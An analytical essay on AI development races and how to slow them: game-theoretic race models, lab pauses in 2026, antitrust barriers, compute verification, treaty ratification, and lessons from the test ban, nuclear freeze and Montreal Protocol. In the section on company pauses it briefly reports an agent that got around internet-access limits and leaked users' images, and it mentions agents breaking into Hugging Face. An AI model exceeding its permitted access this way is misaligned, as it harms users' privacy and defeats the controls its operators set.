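Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. It compares two options:

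- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the laggard can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it cuts corners and wins, it can expect slightly less than *s* − *d*.

Cutting corners is worthwhile when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore maintain safety of at most *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

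With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%, even though neither team has become better at building AI.

Racing leaves both teams worse off. At *e* = 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the laggard 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both had to take full precautions, the leader would still win, and could expect 1, while the laggard could expect 0.5. But a promise to do so would be hard to keep, because once the leader commits to full safety, the laggard can cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

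The danger also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. The table shows results from the 2013 formulas for teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, with enmity set at 0.5.

| What teams know about capability | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 78% | 86% |
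| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

In this model, more teams make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Ignorance about capability is safest because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close.

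The model assumes that the race happens once, that the winner takes everything, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. It leaves out customers, courts and governments. Nobody can measure enmity between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between Washington and Beijing, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### What later models change

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, consider a race with no finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. If going first brings at least a moderate advantage, companies in such a race are still tempted to cut corners, especially when the gap between them is small. But the advantage may be smaller than that, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want. If going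 first is worth little, companies have little reason to trade safety for speed.

Askell and colleagues also list five conditions that help companies cooperate: they trust each other, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose a lot if nobody does, a company that cooperates loses little if others cheat, and a company that cheats gains little. The 2013 model has the shared losses but lacks the last condition, since a company that is behind can win the race by breaking the agreement.

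Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states whose technical knowledge grows over time. Each can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is close behind may use it right away, because taking the risk gives it a real chance of winning, and the danger falls if that state catches up. Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than a tie. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, by contrast, a larger lead never makes the winner less safe.

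Two recent models differ on whether rivals stop racing when the danger becomes great enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Slowing down together is harder to sustain when the firms can hide what their systems can do. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is. Each expects the other to deploy first if it waits, so it faces the threat of catastrophe either way. Its decision therefore depends only on the prize for going first, not on the size of the catastrophe.

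The second result depends on what each side believes the other will do. If this result is right, officials who are convinced that AI is dangerous still won't slow down unless they also have reason to believe that their rivals will.

### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that a new version had dropped the promise and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, since a leader with a small *d* can take few safety precautions if it wants to stay ahead.

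That summer, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Inc. Russia, which draws on TechCrunch, they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the main difficulty had been finding a way to slow down that didn't shut out competitors or look like collusion. He had criticized a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

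In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in September for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He argued that this was necessary because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

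Altman agreed and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want a pact. He argued that each company should set its own pace because users would reject agents that ignored their instructions and the law would hold companies liable for harm (Mathur (2026), *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Those incentives are real, but customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is.

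Several companies did hold back some of their work during the year.

| Company | What it held back |
|---|---|
| Meta | The release of its Muse model, for several months |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of models intended for release, for two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks |

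OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively. The pause followed several incidents, including one in which an agent got around limits on internet access and leaked users' images to public chatbots, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news article that relays TechCrunch. No such incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

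Meta had rejected a joint slowdown, yet it reported the longest delay. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that Meta warned in August that a policy delaying American models by even one month could seriously damage the country's lead. Yet *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta's models had reached the frontier by mid-October. Meta's experience suggests that a company can stay in the race despite a delay of a few months. Forlini concluded that one company's refusal to take part can ruin a coordinated slowdown. Both conclusions can be true, because a company that wants to pause for safety may still fear that a rival will use the time to catch up.

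On November 30 Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. It may lengthen the wait later, and even a short one keeps the company from using a new model on its successor immediately. Still, the difference gives a rough idea of how much more precaution Anthropic thinks developers should take than it will take alone.

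The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limit as safety research improves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits. Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce them. OpenAI suggested setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from newer methods, such as having models reason step by step. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* points out that slowing AI is already hard, and that needing all the frontier developers to agree on how to do it makes it harder.

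### Why companies can't simply make a pact

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A court could treat an agreement to slow AI as a restriction on output or innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Another law protects joint research, but the firm considers that protection only partial.

Companies take less legal risk by sharing technical information about threats than by coordinating AI development. In 2014 US antitrust authorities said that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law if properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development, model capabilities or release dates. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company needed no waiver to discuss safety with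 Anthropic and Google, but Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow one. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest developers of trying to shape the rules in their own favor. Cohere competes with them, but the concern is reasonable, because companies that agree to slow down together could also protect their profits from faster rivals.

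Antitrust lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by calling for a slowdown. He suggests in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that they could have agreed on safety procedures and let the delays follow. Even a shared safety standard can be illegal if companies agree not to exceed it. Carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology agreed to do no more than the law required, and European regulators fined them about $1 billion.

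Four subscribers to AI services have already filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they claim an agreement to slow down would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to competitors arranging it privately. Even if they lose, years of litigation could make companies reluctant to sign such an agreement.

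### Why states would have to take part

A government can get around the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a law have not made a pact. It can also bind a company like Meta that refuses to join. The case for involving other states begins where the reach of a national law ends:

1. A company that must slow down at home will worry about foreign rivals, and so will its government.
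2. Only the foreign government can bind those rivals and let inspectors check that they comply.
3. Inspectors need to know where the advanced chips are. Governments can track chips through export licenses and require the owners of data centers to declare them.

The companies have largely accepted this reasoning. Altman and Pachocki have proposed an international body that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when safety work falls behind, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. But the argument shows only that an effective agreement would need states, and governments may still refuse, or may agree on limits too weak to matter.

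### Checking that the other side complies

The worked example shows roughly how good inspections need to be, and they can deter cheating without being perfect. The laggard can expect 0.5 if both sides keep an agreement on full safety, and almost 0.8 if it cheats and wins. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, and both sides then return to racing, which gives the laggard 0.2. Cheating is worthwhile only if 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* is more than 0.5, which requires *q* to be below one half. Friendlier rivals can manage with weaker inspections. At enmity of 0.25, a one-in-four chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating.

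Most proposals focus on computing power, because chips and the electricity they use are much harder to hide than software. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could check a training run. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model. The developer would later give inspectors a record of how it trained the model, and they would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could train a model on undeclared ones.

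Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a developer secretly used 5% of its declared chips for a banned run, a random check of 100 declared chips would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing all of them. The same check would not detect a run in a hidden data center.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through programs for whistleblowers. If each of six independent checks had only a 20% chance of catching a cheat, there would be a 74% chance that at least one would succeed (1 − 0.8⁶). But Baker and colleagues found that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. Governments could probably count chips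 in large data centers well before they could check what the chips were doing without exposing commercial or military secrets.

Chip monitoring would also miss some of what an agreement might cover. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, so a limit set one year may be too loose the next. Counting chips also can't show whether a company has waited 14 days before using a new model in its own research. Evaluators inside the company could check that, and Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

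METR's work at Anthropic is an early test of this idea. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that letting evaluators in is useful, but that companies have held back some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. If Anthropic hesitates to show its methods to an American nonprofit, it would be far more reluctant to show them to Chinese officials. Inspections might also reveal that two rivals were nearly level, which could make them race harder. An agreement could reduce both problems by having inspectors report only whether each side had complied.

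### The case for staying ahead

Many people who take the dangers seriously still oppose slowing down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a comfortable lead over China to have time for safety work when AI becomes most dangerous. The race model supports this argument. If the leader's advantage falls from 0.2 to 0.1 at enmity of 0.5, the level of safety it can maintain falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. A careful company also has more influence when it is ahead. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices once they see job candidates choosing Anthropic for those practices.

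In the same essay, he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and expects the technology to bring great benefits. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi thinks a lead isn't worth that acceleration if the best safety practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. A lead also helps only if the leader eventually uses it to improve safety, and a company that always fears losing its lead may never decide that it is large enough to do so.

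*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly against trying to win a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It says that racing makes the rival more likely to race too, whereas supporters treat racing as the best choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It also says that supporters may overestimate what the winner gains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials who can't accept second place might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI.

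### The fear of cheating

Opponents of an agreement also argue that a rival would sign it and cheat. A few months' head start might be enough to give a secret program a decisive advantage. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers would make American violations hard to hide, while Chinese officials face far less scrutiny. The agreement could then slow the United States while China continued. If inspectors can't find hidden data centers, this may be reason enough to refuse an agreement.

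The objection is weaker if the side that cheats starts well behind, since it must catch up before anyone notices. The leader can also give the laggard something to lose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact can work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. The pact would also require American companies to share valuable technology with a rival, which many members of Congress would oppose.

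### Export controls and threats

Export controls require no trust in the rival. The United States can limit China's supply of advanced chips to try to increase its lead, then use the extra time for safety. Amodei wants to combine tighter controls with talks. In the race model, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 when enmity is 0.5. But if the controls also double enmity to 1, safety stays at 0.4.

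Beijing seems to see export controls and the call for a slowdown as one policy. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the call as an attempt to curb China's AI with technological barriers. Such statements are partly propaganda, so they don't prove that export controls have made China race harder. The controls also do nothing about competition among American companies, which may be the closer race.

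In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state that came close to dominating others through AI, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Knowing this, each state would hold back. This needs no treaty, and states already have some of the means to carry out the threat. But they would have to know how close a rival was to dominance, which is much of what inspectors would try to find out. A state that overestimated a rival's progress could start a war over an ordinary data center, and the threat would be weaker if developers could spread training across many hidden sites.

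### Is there a race to stop?

Some critics think the race with China is largely imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change economies slowly, because businesses and governments take years to adopt new technology. In that case, a country that builds a better model a few months earlier gains no lasting power over the others. The United States could then adopt strict rules without waiting for China's agreement, and would lose little strategic advantage.

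These arguments are harder to apply to companies, which compete for customers and investors whatever China does. Both works also predate the rapid progress of 2026, when AI was doing a growing share of AI research. If that continues, a small lead could become a large one, and going first would matter more than it has for most technologies. Chinese plans may also have changed since. If American officials prepare for a race that China isn't running, they could still start one, because Chinese officials have to judge American intentions from what the United States builds.

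## Treaties, domestic consent and past campaigns

An agreement between American and Chinese officials to limit AI development could still fail at home. The US Senate might reject it, or Congress might never pass the laws needed to carry it out. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this kind of negotiation a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments and with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups, and a deal has to be acceptable at both levels.

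### Bargaining abroad and at home

Putnam uses "ratification" for any process by which a country accepts or carries out an agreement, whether or not anyone votes. A country's win-set is the range of deals that would get through this process. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose limits on AI training are rated for strictness from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). Legislators in State A will accept limits from 2 to 4, and those in State B will accept limits from 5 to 8, so no deal is possible. A safety campaign then persuades State A's legislators that having no agreement would be dangerous. They become willing to accept limits up to 6, which makes a deal between 5 and 6 possible.

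Hostility to State B can end this opportunity. Suppose a treaty needs 67 votes in State A's 100-member senate, and a spying scandal convinces eight senators who would have supported a deal to oppose any agreement with State B.

| Strictness of the limits | Votes before the scandal | Votes after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 | 67 | 59 |

After the scandal, State A can ratify a treaty at 4 but not at 5, and State B won't accept less than 5, so they can't agree on a treaty even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. These numbers are invented, and the surveys described earlier can't provide real ones because none of them measured Americans' views on a verified deal with China.

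A small win-set can help a negotiator. If State B wants limits of 6, State A's diplomats can reply that their senate will accept only 5. American diplomats did this when negotiating the Panama Canal treaty, warning the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept it. But a government that exaggerates its difficulties may convince the other side that no deal is possible.

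Besides deliberate cheating, Putnam describes involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise sincerely but can't get it accepted at home. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Similarly, a Chinese negotiator who completely trusted an American president would still have reason to worry that the Senate might reject a treaty.

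People are less willing to ratify an agreement when they think having none would do little harm. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries like the United States to make fewer agreements for this reason. Safety campaigners try to convince people that having no agreement would be harmful, but publicity can also make ratification harder. According to Putnam, making an issue political often brings in people who worry less about having no agreement, so fewer possible agreements could be ratified. This seems to have happened in the Panama Canal negotiations.

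Domestic disagreement can also make a deal easier. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised new efforts to speed up growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to end controls on American oil prices. A powerful minority in each government already wanted what the other countries were asking for. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public but privately favored the stimulus, and the summit helped him overcome his opponents. Officials in Washington or Beijing who already want AI limits could use foreign pressure in the same way, if such officials exist and have some power.

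A package can also win over people who oppose one part of it. Carter could offer more jobs from faster growth abroad to Americans who disliked higher oil prices. Congress could not have provided those jobs by itself. An AI agreement might combine limits on training with access to chips, but granting that access could lose more votes in Washington than the limits gained.

The theory is easier to apply after a negotiation than before it. An analyst who knows that talks failed can always draw two ranges that don't overlap. Putnam admits that the governments at Bonn mostly misjudged each other's politics. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archives on the talks to end the Vietnam War to challenge Putnam's account of how leaders bargain. A leader may care more about being seen to negotiate than about reaching a deal.

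### How the United States gives consent

The president negotiates treaties, but a treaty binds the United States only if two thirds of the Senate consents. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes this route and the alternatives.

| Route | Approval needed from Congress | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | Chemical Weapons Convention |
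| Congressional-executive agreement | A law passed by both houses | 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms |
| Sole executive agreement | None | 1973 Vietnam peace agreement |
| Non-binding commitment | None | 1975 Helsinki Accords |

With 56 Senate seats, the Democrats would need 11 Republican votes to ratify a treaty if every senator voted. A congressional-executive agreement would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House, so the Democrats would need only four Republican votes in the Senate. In the invented example, State A could still have accepted limits of 5 by this route after the scandal, with 64 votes in the Senate.

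Congress has protected its role in arms control. A 1961 law generally bars the government from agreeing to limit American forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without a treaty or new legislation. The Senate has also declared that it would consider such agreements only as treaties. A cap on training commercial models might not count as a limit on weapons, but a cap that covered military AI probably would.

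Even after ratification, many treaties don't create rules that American courts can enforce until Congress passes legislation. A treaty limiting private AI companies would probably need such legislation, and its inspectors would need a budget.

Presidents increasingly avoid submitting international agreements to the Senate. Mulligan cites estimates that executive agreements make up more than 90% of America's binding international agreements. Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* reports that Barack Obama sent the Senate only 38 treaties in eight years, and that it approved 15 of them while he was in office. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes how presidents have also turned to agreements with no legal force, which nobody had to report systematically to Congress.

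One such commitment was probably the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. Since 2023 the government has had to report important non-binding deals to Congress, but the rule exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. These agencies are the most interested in dangerous AI, so Congress might not hear about an informal understanding with a rival.

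Non-binding agreements are quick to make but easy to abandon. Donald Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after his predecessor made it. But Senate approval doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had no end date, yet the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would stop observing its terms, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

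A way out of an agreement can make a government more willing to join. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines China and the NATO countries capping the computing power used to train a model. Finke looked at major arms and environmental agreements and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. The agreements mostly covered what happens when one country wants to leave.

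For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organization would work out when development could safely speed up. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, only about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. The short notice might reassure senators who fear being trapped, but it would make the agreement less reassuring to everyone else.

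### Consent without competitive elections

Governments without competitive elections also need some form of consent. Putnam gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. In China, a standing committee of the national legislature formally decides whether to ratify important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders make the real decision. They then depend on ministries, the army, local officials and companies to carry it out. A data center operator, for example, can undermine a limit by ignoring it.

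A leader under less domestic pressure can accept a wider range of deals, which should make agreement easier. But this freedom also weakens the leader's bargaining position, because foreign negotiators won't believe that voters or legislators would block a deal. A Yugoslav negotiator said of a territorial settlement in 1954 that his government could always influence public opinion if it wanted to.

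Chinese leaders pay attention to the public, particularly when it is angry at foreigners. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that they allowed protests after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Leaders can permit protests to signal that compromise would be politically risky at home, or stop them to leave room for a deal. Foreign observers therefore can't treat nationalist anger in China as a simple measure of what its leaders could accept. Outsiders also have more trouble seeing disagreement inside the Party than in the Senate, so American negotiators would have a less reliable estimate of China's win-set than Chinese negotiators would have of the American one.

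### Would voters punish a broken promise?

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that these costs help rivals judge each other's intentions. A leader who expects voters to punish a bluff has less reason to bluff, so a public threat is more believable. Fearon expected this to give democracies an advantage because their leaders answer to more people.

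Tomz (2007) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Respondents read about an international crisis, and Tomz varied whether the president made a threat and failed to carry it out. Respondents disapproved of empty threats under a wide range of conditions, and more strongly the further the president had escalated.

Audience costs theory is about military threats, but something similar might hold governments to an AI agreement. A president who publicly promised to limit AI training could lose support for breaking that promise. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* makes this plausible by arguing that if people care about consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. Finke also assumes that governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but with other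 countries rather than with voters.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- leaders avoid clear threats because they want to keep their options open;
- voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier statement;
- voters care about national honor whether or not the leader has made a threat;
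- authoritarian governments don't interpret democratic threats as the theory requires.

They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

Real crises are an imperfect test of audience costs because leaders who fear these costs will avoid situations that would trigger them, so the costs could be important even if researchers don't observe them. Surveys are imperfect too, because respondents see only what the researcher tells them, while a real president can offer excuses. Snyder and Borghard describe leaders who claimed that the rival's action wasn't the kind they had warned about. An AI company or its government could just as easily say that a new model fell outside the agreed definition.

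If Snyder and Borghard are right, an AI agreement would be only as secure as public support for the limits it set. Voters who still wanted those limits might punish a president for abandoning the agreement, but voters who had come to fear China more than AI probably would not.

### The 1963 test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth, a danger that parents could understand. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against testing, and groups such as the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and Women Strike for Peace organized protests.

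American, British and Soviet officials spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could detect most underground explosions from a distance, but they could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. President John F. Kennedy also had to consider senators who thought seven were too few.

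The two sides then dropped underground tests from the proposal. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space without entering each other's territory, so the dispute about inspections no longer mattered. Negotiators finished the treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks that July.

The treaty still had to pass the Senate. Early letters to Congress were heavily against it, and Kennedy helped organize a citizens' committee to campaign for it. He won over the military chiefs by promising to continue underground tests and to stay ready to resume the tests the treaty banned. Much of the public followed him on the treaty, with support in Harris polls rising from about half of Americans in July to about four fifths in September. The Senate consented by 80 to 19.

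Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives them much of the credit for pushing governments toward a ban. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) connects the treaty to a broader settlement in Europe, in which the Soviet Union wanted West Germany to remain without nuclear weapons. Others emphasize the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The protests explain well why fallout became a political problem, but they don't explain why a deal came in the summer of 1963, because they had been going on for years.

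The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, underground, and France and China refused to sign. Public pressure for a complete ban weakened once fallout, the most visible harm, had declined, much as the thermostatic model would predict.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the defense researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread quickly. Perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved freeze referendums in nine of the ten states that held them. National polls put support at around 70%, but it fell to a minority when pollsters told respondents that the Soviet Union could cheat without getting caught.

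The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, and the Senate set one aside. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, supported a freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan. The superpowers never adopted a freeze. But in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles and allowed inspectors into each country. The Senate consented to the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

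Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the movement helped push the Reagan administration into arms talks and made it harder to abandon them. The timing partly supports his argument. Talks on long-range weapons began in June 1982, less than three weeks after the New York demonstration. But talks on the missiles covered by the INF Treaty had begun in November 1981, when protests were much larger in Europe than in America.

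Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) puts more weight on Reagan's own fear of nuclear war. In late 1983 he learned that Soviet officials might have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack, and he adopted a more conciliatory tone in January 1984. Reagan's admirers credit his military buildup instead, and many historians emphasize Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons. These explanations are compatible. Protesters could make it politically harder for Reagan to refuse to negotiate, but the American public had little influence over whether the Soviet government would accept inspections.

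Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes American and Soviet scientists who met for decades and carried proposals to their governments. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Soviet officials had long treated such monitoring as a cover for spying.

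Gorbachev had also refused to sign a missile treaty unless Reagan limited his planned missile defenses. Soviet scientists argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat those defenses, and in February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition. Evangelista thinks the scientists had unusual influence because power was centralized. Soviet leaders were hard to reach, but once persuaded, they could change policy quickly. American scientists could reach officials much more easily, but then had to build a coalition.

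This is the best historical argument for having AI researchers from rival countries meet regularly, even when their governments are hostile. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, also finds that scholars point to expert communities, shared norms and transparency where formal verification is too difficult. But the Soviet scientists succeeded under a leader who was already looking for a way out of the arms race. Many of them had made similar arguments to his predecessors with less success.

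### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Public interest then faded, and world production began to grow again in the 1980s.

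In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Reagan's government had been divided over the limits. When the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people rely on hats and sunglasses, newspapers ridiculed him, which helped officials who wanted strong limits. The Senate consented to the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

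DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed further regulation. In 1986 it accepted the idea of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) argues that DuPont expected to profit by selling replacements, because international rules would create a market for them and bind its European competitors too. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) shows that many replacements weren't ready when governments negotiated the limits, and that the prospect of regulation made companies work harder to develop them.

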